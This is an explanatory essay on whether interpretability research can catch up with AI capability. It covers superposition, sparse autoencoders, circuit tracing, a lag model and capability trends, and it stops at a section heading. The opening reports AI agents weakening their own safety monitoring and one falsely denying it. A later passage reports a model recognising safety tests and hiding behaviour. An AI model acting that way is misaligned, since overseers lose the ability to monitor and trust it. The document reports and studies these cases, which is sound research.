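# Will AI systems stay opaque? Whether understanding can catch up with capability

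## What it means that nobody can fully explain an AI system

An AI system is opaque when the people who build or use it cannot say why it produced a given output. Today's most capable systems are opaque even to the companies that make them. In October 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that two of its agents (AI programs that carry out computer tasks with little supervision) had treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one had then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). OpenAI did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". It had not determined whether the agents had followed instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026).

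The company that built these models can read every number inside them, but it could not use those numbers to explain what the models did. Interpretability researchers try to work out what models learn and why they behave as they do. Their understanding may catch up with the systems they study, or people may go on relying on machines they cannot explain. Which is more likely depends on where the opacity comes from and how much has to be clear before people say they understand a system.

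### Why ordinary software is different

A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that option in. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses this example in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* to contrast ordinary software with his company's AI systems. When such a system summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it picks one word over another, or why it occasionally makes a mistake. Large conventional programs can also be too big for any one programmer to understand in full, but each line has an author and usually a purpose, and a patient engineer can follow the program from the customer's tap to the payment.

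People write the procedure that trains a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models, but nobody writes the network's equivalent of lines of code. They choose the network's general layout, the data, and an objective, a score for how good an output is. A language model usually starts with the objective of predicting the next piece of text. The network begins with random weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part of it affects another. The procedure feeds in a passage, compares the network's prediction with the text that follows, works out which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. The result is a file of billions or trillions of numbers that no person chose. People specify how models learn but not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues put it in *Understanding AI from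 the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research.

The basic training procedure rewards weights that predict well, whether or not anyone can make sense of them. Amodei compares the process to growing a plant, where the gardener provides water, light and a trellis but doesn't control the exact shape.

### Three sources of opacity

Training is only one reason people cannot explain a system. Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), distinguished three reasons. First, companies and governments keep some systems secret to protect a commercial advantage or to stop people from gaming them. Second, many people lack the expertise to follow code even when they can see it. Third, the scale and form of machine learning can prevent even an expert with full access from understanding a system, because the computation adjusts and combines a huge number of quantities at once, which is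 unlike the way people reason.

Disclosure can address secrecy, and teaching or a competent intermediary can address the lack of expertise, but neither addresses the third source of opacity. In practice the three combine. An outside researcher who studies a closed model, one whose weights the developer does not publish, faces secrecy in addition to the other obstacles. OpenAI in October faced almost only the third source, since the company has access to its own systems and employs the experts.

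Can research ever remove that third kind? Philosophers of science faced a similar question earlier about computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, roughly the steps that matter for knowing whether and why the result holds. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Study can therefore end ordinary opacity but not essential opacity, at least for creatures like us.

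In the simplest designs, a network with a hundred billion weights performs about a hundred billion multiplications to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. A person checking one multiplication per second without stopping would need more than 3,000 years for a single token. If every multiplication is a relevant element, then large networks are essentially opaque to human beings.

But Humphreys allows that what counts as relevant can vary. One reader of a mathematical proof needs a step that another finds too trivial to mention. Humphreys also quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who says that a computer following every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape in which nobody could recognise temperature or turbulence. Physicists still understand water because they have those higher-level terms. Humphreys grants that if mathematicians found exact solutions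 to replace a simulation's brute calculation, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear.

So the 3,000 years do not settle the matter. It depends on whether neural networks have an equivalent of temperature, a much shorter description that is still true of the machine. There may be no such description, or it may cover only some of what a network does. All water molecules obey the same laws, but a trained network could turn out to be largely a collection of special cases.

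### The parts researchers look for

The candidates for that shorter description start from the network's smallest units, its *neurons*, which are arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The resulting numbers are called *activations*. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the activations change with every input, so researchers examine them to see what the network does with a particular question.

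Some neurons come close to standing for a single thing, but many respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for *features*, patterns of activation, often spread over many neurons, that stand for something identifiable, such as a topic or a grammatical role. Barez and colleagues also require that turning the pattern up or down change the model's behaviour in the corresponding way. Without that test, a pattern might accompany a topic but have no effect on the answer.

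A common explanation for the muddle among neurons is *superposition*, the storing of more features than the network has neurons. Suppose that a layer has *d* neurons and holds *m* features, with *m* much larger than *d*. The features cannot each have a neuron of their own, so their patterns must overlap. The smallest case is easy to work through. Take two neurons and three features, and write each feature as a pair of activations:

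- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Drawn as arrows, these pairs point in three directions at equal angles. Each of the three features changes the first neuron's value, so we can't tell from that value alone which features are present. A better method is to measure how far the activations point along each arrow, by multiplying the two pairs number by number and adding the results. When only A is present, the reading is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so A stands out. When B and C are present together, the activations add up to (−1, 0), and B and C each read only 0.5. Overlapping storage therefore works as long as few features are present at once. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many arrows that are nearly at right angles to each other, so the interference between any two is small.

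Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can come to respond to several things even when there are enough neurons for each thing to have its own.

A *circuit* is a set of connected features or components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Features are roughly the concepts a network represents, and one would look at circuits to find the procedures that use them.

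*Chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model writes in ordinary language before its answer or action, is another kind of evidence. But this text is also an output of the network, so it may not match the computation that led to the answer.

### Four standards of understanding

People who disagree about whether AI systems are understandable often have different standards in mind. Understanding a system can mean describing a part of it, tracing one behaviour, predicting its behaviour in new situations, or guaranteeing that behaviour. An example from Amodei can illustrate all four standards. A user asks a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answers "Austin".

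To *describe* part of a network is to say what it represents. For example, a researcher may find a pattern of activation that appears whenever the text is about Texas, however it is worded, and at no other time. This doesn't show what the pattern contributed to a particular answer.

To *trace* is to follow the steps from this question to this answer. In Amodei's account, the "Dallas" feature activates the "Texas" feature through a circuit for "located within", and "Texas" and "capital" together then activate "Austin". Researchers can test this by suppressing "Texas" and putting "California" in its place, which should change the answer to "Sacramento". A network that had memorised "Dallas, capital, Austin" as a block would also answer "Austin" originally but would fail this test, so researchers can't tell from the original answer alone which route a network used. A network may also use both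 routes at once, so a researcher can find a real one and miss the other.

To *predict* is to say beforehand what the model will do in situations nobody has tried. For example, it might be asked about a village that hardly appears in the training data, or about Portland, which could be in Oregon or Maine, or the user might insist that Dallas is in Oklahoma. A good trace helps but is not strictly necessary, since people can also extrapolate from a long record of past answers. However, less of that record is relevant when conditions change. OpenAI's two candidate explanations fit the same recorded acts but imply different future ones. An agent that over-applies instructions should leave a monitor alone once someone plainly tells it to, while an agent with a tendency to evade monitoring might find another way around it.

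To *guarantee* something is to establish that it holds for every input in a stated range. A guarantee might be that no wording of the question will get "Houston", or that wrong answers will stay below one in a million. Ordinary testing cannot establish the first when there are too many possible wordings to try. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present, but not that it is absent.

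The four levels are not strictly ordered, and opacity could be temporary at some and lasting at others. Opacity at the level of description looks the most temporary. Researchers can read and alter any activation in a network, which nobody can do with a living brain, and better tools should let them name more of its parts. Some opacity may remain, because a network can use concepts for which people have no words.

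Researchers might eventually trace any given model to their satisfaction. But if stronger models keep arriving before they finish, people would always be using one that is still opaque.

People could get much better at predicting what an AI system will do while remaining poor at tracing how it does it, at least for narrow and repetitive uses. Prediction is much harder for an agent that works for days in surroundings its makers never saw. A permanent limit is most plausible for guarantees, since there are proofs that some kinds of explanation are impossible. Modest guarantees about narrow behaviours may still be possible even if sweeping ones are not.

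### The gap as it stands

Barez and colleagues define the *interpretability gap* as the disparity between what models do (their capabilities and behaviours) and what people understand about how they do it (their internal mechanisms). *Understanding-capability gap* is a clumsier name, but it mentions both sides. The definition does not set a standard for understanding, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the standard chosen. In the same year, the gap could narrow if the standard is being able to describe a model and widen if the standard is being able to give guarantees about it.

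The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, finds that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). This is because models have billions or trillions of parameters and spread information across many neurons. Techniques for looking inside models rely on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. Developers also cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model.

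Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet measurable reliability thresholds. Computer scientists cannot yet give comparable robust assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, or even that it will consistently complete its tasks correctly. According to Bengio and colleagues, the lack of interpretability makes it harder to design oversight and safety tests, and to decide who is liable when a system causes harm.

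Their evidence stops before December 2025. Barez and colleagues cover methods up to mid-2026 and are not much more optimistic about mechanistic interpretability, the branch that studies a network's internal parts and how they cause its behaviour. Its explanations are often incomplete, and its methods can scale poorly to large models and to behaviour that unfolds over many tokens. Finding the mechanism behind a behaviour also does not necessarily make it possible to control that behaviour. They still call these "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". They work in the field themselves, and their judgement is easier to accept for tracing than for guarantees.

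## How the distance between capability and understanding grows or shrinks

Interpretability could make progress without catching up, because the models keep changing too. If models improve faster than the methods for explaining them, people could understand more capable models every year and still fall further behind the best ones.

A little algebra shows when that happens. Put capability on a scale where steady progress makes a straight line. For a quantity that doubles at regular intervals, this is a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling adds the same amount. At time *t*, counted in years, the best model then has capability

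C(t) = ct

where *c* is the growth per year. Now fix one standard of understanding, such as tracing a certain kind of behaviour, and let U(t) be the capability of the strongest model that people understand to that standard:

U(t) = ut − d

Here *u* is the yearly advance in understanding and *d* is how far behind it is at time zero. The *lag* is the time between models reaching a level of capability and people understanding models of that level. To find it, ask when the best models were at the level people understand today. That was at an earlier time *s*, when cs = ut − d, so s = (ut − d)/c. The lag is the time from *s* until now:

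L(t) = t − (ut − d)/c = (1 − u/c)t + d/c

The last term, d/c, is the lag at the start, and the term before it determines whether the lag grows or shrinks. If *u* is smaller than *c*, the lag grows for as long as both rates hold. If the rates are equal, it stays at d/c. If *u* is larger, the lag shrinks and reaches zero at t = d/(u − c).

Take c = 1 and d = 2, so that understanding starts two years behind:

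| Advance in understanding (*u*) | Lag at the start | Lag after two years | Lag after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 1.5 | 2 years | 1 year | none |

After year four, the formula gives a negative lag for the bottom row, which would mean people understand models nobody has built yet. A good theory could make that possible, but a method that needs a finished model could not.

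Better AI might speed up both building models and explaining them. If it multiplies both rates by the same number, the ratio u/c doesn't change, so neither does whether the lag eventually grows or shrinks. Suppose both rates in the top row double at time zero. In year four, the lag is three years instead of four, but the best model is six units ahead of the best understood one instead of four, because capability now advances two units a year. The lag also goes back to growing by half a year every year. To catch up, people need AI to speed up explanation more than it speeds up model building. Slowing model building would also raise u/c.

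All this assumes a sensible scale for capability, and Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that there isn't one. No measure of AI has a unit that always stands for the same amount of "better", as a degree Celsius does for "hotter". If Lewis is right, *c* and *u* mean little on their own. This objection affects the lag less, because the lag is measured in years. Stretching the capability scale in any way that keeps models in the same order bends both lines together, so the time between them at a given height stays the same. But the scale does affect whether the lines are straight, and so whether anyone can extend them into the future.

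### How fast capability is growing

The best-known estimate of *c* comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. It hires professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve of success rate against task length. A model's *time horizon* is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, this measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended. Success rates can also vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of around two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

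According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. The doubling time is 131 days (interval 107 to 161) for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. At the 131-day rate, *c* is about 2.8 doublings a year (between 2.3 and 3.4), so task length grows about sevenfold each year.

These figures depend on the choice of tasks. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 was 165 days before METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and revised some of the old ones. In a January note for METR (2026), one of the method's main authors warned that many people overstate its precision. The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves, though. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact.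 A systematic error as large as the spread between different people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The lag model depends mostly on the rate, so these errors should affect it less. The analysis did not test whether METR's stronger professionals took the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

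*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR estimates a time horizon of five or six minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Some of the very fast growth since 2024 may therefore come from models passing through this easier range.

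The newest models are largely too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR's page has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In January the test had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also "getting harder to measure".

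The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Models without such reasoning had improved by 6 points a year. These figures use data up to 1 September 2026. The best score was 147.5 in June 2025 and 162.5 a year later.

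A December 2025 edition of Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* estimated the rate of improvement since the start of 2024 at 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. In an earlier analysis of four measures, Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models on three of them, but it found no acceleration on the fourth. Several other curves fitted the data nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate.

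Some evidence suggests that *c* has risen again. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the underlying scores, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

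Other analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively guesses AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, C(t) curves upwards instead of rising in a straight line, and understanding would have to accelerate too to keep the lag from growing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR's findings to mean that full recursive self-improvement, with AI systems building their own successors, could be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation.

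Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do. Naam compared horizons extrapolated from them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect *c*, because it would only shift the whole line down. But Naam also finds that the horizon on OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply, which does affect *c*. If AI improves more slowly on messy work than on tidy tests, interpretability has more time to catch up than the benchmarks suggest, at least for the behaviour that matters in that work.

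All of these numbers measure only capability. To keep pace with the trend since 2024, understanding would have to advance by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's scale, and probably by more now. There is no established index of understanding to compare with that rate, and the nearest substitute is a set of dates.

### From a model's release to a study of its insides

Four well-known cases suggest that the wait between a model's release and a notable study of its internals has disappeared. OpenAI released GPT-2 small in February 2019, and Kevin Wang and colleagues published the first detailed account of one of its circuits in November 2022. The other three models are Anthropic's, and the company's own researchers studied them. Anthropic examined the last of these, Claude Opus 4.6, before release and reported the findings in the *system card*, the document in which a developer describes its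 tests of a new model.

A model's own release date is a poor starting point for the lag, however. A company can study a small new model on the day it comes out and still be far behind the best models. The lag as defined above starts when any model first reached that level of capability. Epoch AI's scores make it possible to work this out roughly for the three Anthropic models:

| Model studied | Released | Study published | Wait since its own release | Time since any model first scored as high | Index points behind the best model |
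|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | February 2019 | November 2022 | 3 years 8 months | not scored | not scored |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 March 2024 | 21 May 2024 | 11 weeks | 14 months | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22 October 2024 | 27 March 2025 | 5 months | 11 to 12 months | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | none | 8 weeks | 1 |

Epoch AI dates Claude 3 Sonnet to 29 February, the date in its version name, but Anthropic announced it on 4 March. Claude 3.5 Haiku went on sale about two weeks after its announcement. Neither difference matters much, but the uncertainty in the scores matters more. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score of 127.4 has a 90% interval of 120 to 130, so the best models may have reached its level as early as March 2023, with GPT-4.

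By this measure, the lag fell from 14 months to about two in less than two years. The table also shows a real case in which the distance grew as the lag shrank, as in the worked example. Between the second and third studies, the lag fell by two or three months, but the distance from the best model grew from 9 points to 15 because reasoning models had arrived and models were now gaining more points each month.

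Explanatory methods have caught up in *reach*, meaning the size and recency of the models they can be applied to. Over the period covered by the three Anthropic studies, the capability of the model under study rose by 35 points and that of the best available model by 27. On those figures, *u* has been greater than *c*. But three studies from one company are weak evidence of a trend, and they leave out all the models that nobody examined closely. They also reflect Anthropic's access to its own models, which it can start studying before the public has heard of them. Outsiders have to wait for a release and may never get the weights.

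The length of the wait for GPT-2 also depends on which studies count as notable. In June 2019, four months after the model's release, Jesse Vig and Yonatan Belinkov published an analysis of how it uses *attention*, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier words. Similarly, Barez and colleagues recount how Zeiler and Fergus showed in 2014 that the early layers of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, detected edges and that deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Researchers have often been quick to describe parts of a new network, but they did not trace a behaviour in GPT-2 through its components until 2022.

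This makes it hard to put the series into the formula, which needs one fixed standard. Wang and colleagues traced a single grammatical skill. The Claude 3 Sonnet study described features, the Claude 3.5 Haiku study traced a selection of behaviours, and the work on Claude Opus 4.6 investigated particular things that had come up in testing. None came close to explaining everything its model does. The dates don't show a method's *depth*, which is how much of a model's behaviour or computation the method accounts for.

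Suppose understanding a network required a complete explanation of it. Researchers have had the weights of GPT-2 small, which is tiny compared with today's models, for nearly eight years and still have no such explanation. By that standard, *u* has been zero for language models of any practical use, and the lag has grown by a year every year.

### Technologies that worked before anyone could explain them

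In *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019), Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain uses the term *intellectual debt* for what builds up when people find that something works, start using it, and leave the explanation for later. Like financial debt, it can be well worth taking on. Someone with a headache in 1900 did better to take an aspirin than to wait until scientists could explain how it worked. Zittrain worries more about debts that combine. If one unexplained system acts on the output of another, they can go wrong together in ways that nobody would have found by testing each alone.

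Many such debts lasted a long time. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but it was 1971 before the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and fever. Zittrain says that nobody had a convincing explanation until 1995, the year a study of the structure of the enzyme that makes them showed how aspirin blocks it. The two dates differ because they reflect different standards of explanation.

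General anaesthesia is still only partly understood. William Morton demonstrated ether on a surgical patient in Boston in 1846. Researchers have since identified many of the proteins that anaesthetics act on, but they have not settled how those effects add up to a loss of consciousness. Surgery has still become much safer, because anaesthetists know from long experience what a given dose does and watch the patient throughout. They can predict a dose's effects well without fully understanding the mechanism because the drugs stay the same from year to year and human bodies are broadly alike. AI agents, however, change from year to year, and the work people give them varies widely.

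A complete wiring diagram does not guarantee an explanation either. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons and several thousand connections. Forty years later nobody can reliably predict a worm's behaviour from the map. This is the most discouraging of the comparisons, since a developer who has a model's weights also has a complete map, with far more connections to make sense of. But the worm's map shows only which neurons are connected, not how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. A neural network's weights specify both. The worm therefore leaves open how much people could explain with the wiring, the connection strengths and a full record of activity.

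Aspirin, ether and the worm also differ from AI in that they didn't change while people studied them. When the thing to be explained doesn't change, *c* is zero, and any continued progress will eventually explain it unless part of the answer is permanently out of reach. Vane could use a century of earlier chemistry on the same molecule that Bayer had sold in 1899. By contrast, Epoch AI's list shows a new record among reasoning models every seven or eight weeks between September 2024 and June 2026. Anthropic released the successor to Claude Opus 4.6 after ten weeks. By the time a five-month study is finished, the maker of the model it describes may well have replaced that model twice.

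Steam engines are a closer match because they did change. Thomas Newcomen built a working engine in 1712, and James Watt's design of the 1760s burned far less coal, both without a sound theory of heat and work. Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of one in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson put thermodynamics on a firm footing around 1850, when engines had been improving for well over a century. Understanding still caught up, which in the lag model is a jump in *u*, because the theory covered all heat engines. Carnot's limit on efficiency applies even to engines that nobody had yet designed.

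Something similar could happen with neural networks if what researchers learn about one model holds for the next. There is some reason to expect this, because most leading language models have shared a basic design, the *transformer*, since it appeared in 2017. Researchers can therefore reuse a method that works on one model on its successor, which may largely explain why the reach of these methods improved so quickly. But a theory that carried over would be more useful than a method, because it would tell researchers something about a new model before they examined it. Carnot could make true claims about an engine before it ran, while interpretability researchers mostly have to study each new model directly.

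Such cases are a biased sample, because people tend to remember the technologies that worked before anyone could explain them. The laser rarely appears on lists like this one because the theory came first. Albert Einstein described the process it relies on in 1917, and nobody built a laser until 1960. The historical record does show that people will depend on something for generations without understanding it, and that the explanation often comes eventually. It gives little guidance on how long that will take when the technology changes every few months.

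AI has two advantages that none of the older technologies had. One is better evidence. Researchers can alter any activation in a network, and they can also save its exact state and repeat the run thousands of times. An anaesthetist can't return a patient to the moment before losing consciousness and try again. This should make *u* much higher than it was for drugs or worms, so 72 years would be a poor guess for how long it takes to explain a mechanism in a language model.

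The other advantage is that AI models can do some of the explaining. They can write the code for an experiment, run it and suggest what a feature stands for, including one in their own network. However, the same models also help to build their successors, and METR's guess of 80% is an attempt to measure how much that help contributes. If capability at Anthropic really is advancing twice as fast as before, understanding that used to keep up exactly would also have to advance twice as fast to keep up now.

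## Taking trained models apart

The best-known method of looking for a shorter description of a trained network has four steps. Researchers record the network's activations, break them into features, link the features into a circuit, and alter parts of the circuit to see whether the network's behaviour changes as expected. Each step leaves out part of the network, so how deeply the method can explain it depends on how much is left after all four.

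### From activations to features

In a transformer, each token has a running list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads the list and adds its own results to it, so the list halfway through the network shows what the first half has computed. Researchers run the model on a large amount of ordinary text and save these lists, or the activations of the neurons in one layer.

They then train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations into many features, of which few are active at once. Call the list of activations x. The autoencoder gives each of its *m* features a strength, f₁ to fₘ, which can be zero but not negative. It rebuilds the activations by multiplying each feature's pattern, dᵢ, by its strength and adding up the results:

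x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

(The full version also adds a constant.) Every pattern has length one. Training adjusts the patterns, and the rule for choosing strengths, to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a penalty on feature strength, weighted by λ.

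The overlapping features A, B and C from the earlier example show why training needs the penalty on feature strengths. When only A is present, the activations are (1, 0), and the autoencoder can rebuild them exactly by setting A to 1. But B and C add up to (−1, 0), so setting A to 2 and B and C to 1 each also rebuilds them exactly. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first solution and 0.4 for the second, so training favours the first. The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate how strong features are. Setting A to 0.95 gives a penalty of 0.095 and an error of 0.0025, which total slightly less than the 0.1 for setting A to 1. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

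Researchers don't specify which features the autoencoder should find. They name the features afterwards by reading the passages that activate each one most strongly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) split the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features, including some for DNA sequences and legal language. Seven months later, Anthropic's researchers extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. When they raised a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

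### From features to a circuit

A list of features doesn't show how they affect one another. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing these effects, called *circuit tracing*, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers first built a *replacement model*, in which 30 million features replace the model's neurons. The features can do this because their autoencoder uses the residual stream at one layer to predict what the neurons in that layer and later ones will add to the stream, whereas an ordinary autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives.

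For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later feature and to the answer. If the "Dallas" feature has a strength of 4 and its connection to "Texas" has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2. The researchers hold the model's attention fixed as it was on that prompt, which makes the contributions add up but means the resulting graph can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. They then delete the minor connections and group similar features by hand.

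The graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to intervene in the original model. One prompt asked for a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" became active before the model began the second line, which then ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". It had apparently chosen the rhyme first and then written the line to reach it, which nobody could have established from the finished poem.

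Circuit tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published mostly the successes. Even a successful graph covered only part of the mechanism, and understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours. An agent that works for a day may produce many thousands of words. Circuit tracing can explain chosen moments in such a run, but people would need another way to choose them.

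### How much the features account for

The share of a model that features explain depends on how one measures it. The *fraction of variance explained* compares the autoencoder's errors with those of a crude guess that always gives the average activations:

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean‖²)

A score of 0 is no better than the average, and 1 is perfect. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet scored at least 0.65.

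A harsher test puts the rebuilt activations back into the model and checks how well it still predicts text. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2024 with GPT-4 and an autoencoder of 16 million features. The patched model performed like one trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. Studying circuits requires autoencoders at several layers, which can reduce performance further.

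Bushnaq complained that the usual way of reporting scores hides this. A language model's prediction loss falls very slowly as compute increases. In a scaling law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, so dividing the compute by ten raises the loss by only about 12%. A rise in loss that looks small can therefore cancel most of the improvement from a much larger training run.

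Autoencoders tend to miss rare things. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but the largest autoencoder trained on it had features for only about 60% of them. Features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting point. When Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from different starting points in 2025, only about 30% of the features matched in one case. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the method's failure modes, along with *absorption*, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for words beginning with S may not activate on "short" because the feature for that word already carries the information. A researcher who relied on the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't know "short" begins with S.

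By 2025, researchers could describe millions of features and trace some short computations, but they could not rebuild a large model from the parts they had named. Two lines of work in 2026 take different approaches, one looking only for what a model is ready to put into words and the other returning to the analysis of neurons.

### Reading what a model is ready to say

In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that specialised parts of the brain do most of its processing, and that a small selection of information becomes available to all of them at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates this with people's ability to report a deliberate plan to go shopping, but not the adjustments that keep them upright while they read. The company's full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, presents evidence that language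 models have something similar to this workspace.

The researchers found it with a tool called the *Jacobian lens*. A language model converts the last state of the residual stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary. To build the lens, the researchers calculate how a small change to the residual stream at an earlier layer would alter that last state, both for the current token and for later ones, and average the effect over a thousand prompts:

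J = average of (change in h_final) / (change in h)

Here h is the residual stream at the earlier layer and h_final is its last state. Both are long lists, so J is a table of rates of change, one for each pair of entries. To read a particular activation, they multiply it by this table and then by W, the weights that the model itself uses to produce its scores:

scores = W · norm(J · h)

The function norm only rescales the numbers. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

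The averaging separates a general tendency to mention something from a one-off effect. Suppose pushing the activations in one direction raises the score for "Spanish" at a rate of 2 in one text, 3 in another and 4 in a third. The average is 3, so the direction counts as one that gets the model to mention Spanish. If the rates were instead 3 in one text and −3 in another, they would average to zero and the direction would not count.

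When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, its answer contained only the count. As it counted, the lens showed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", as well as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. On other prompts, the lens showed the model detecting a bug in code or identifying search results as an attempt to smuggle in instructions.

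In some safety tests, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test. Removing those representations could bring out hidden malicious behaviour. If a model's good behaviour depends on recognising tests, good test results are a poor guide to how it will behave in other situations.

The paper also tests a prediction of its theory. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say if interrupted should change how it behaves when it isn't interrupted. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in uninterrupted conversations too, and removing the new representations largely reversed the improvement. This is stronger evidence than a list of plausible words, which people can easily read too much into.

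But the lens covers only a small part of what a model does. Most of the model's features lie outside the *J-space*, the set of activations that a few of the lens's patterns can rebuild. With the J-space suppressed, the model still writes fluently and makes many automatic inferences, though it struggles with more complex reasoning. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation that reproduces a small example on an open model, describes an intervention that disrupts a model's ability to report that a text is in Spanish and to reason about that fact, while the model still handles the language automatically. A harmful habit that ran entirely on automatic processing might never show up in the lens. The lens's readings are also mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Its basic version covers only concepts that fit in a single token, while natural language autoencoders avoid this limit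 by describing activations in sentences.

### Whether larger models are harder to read

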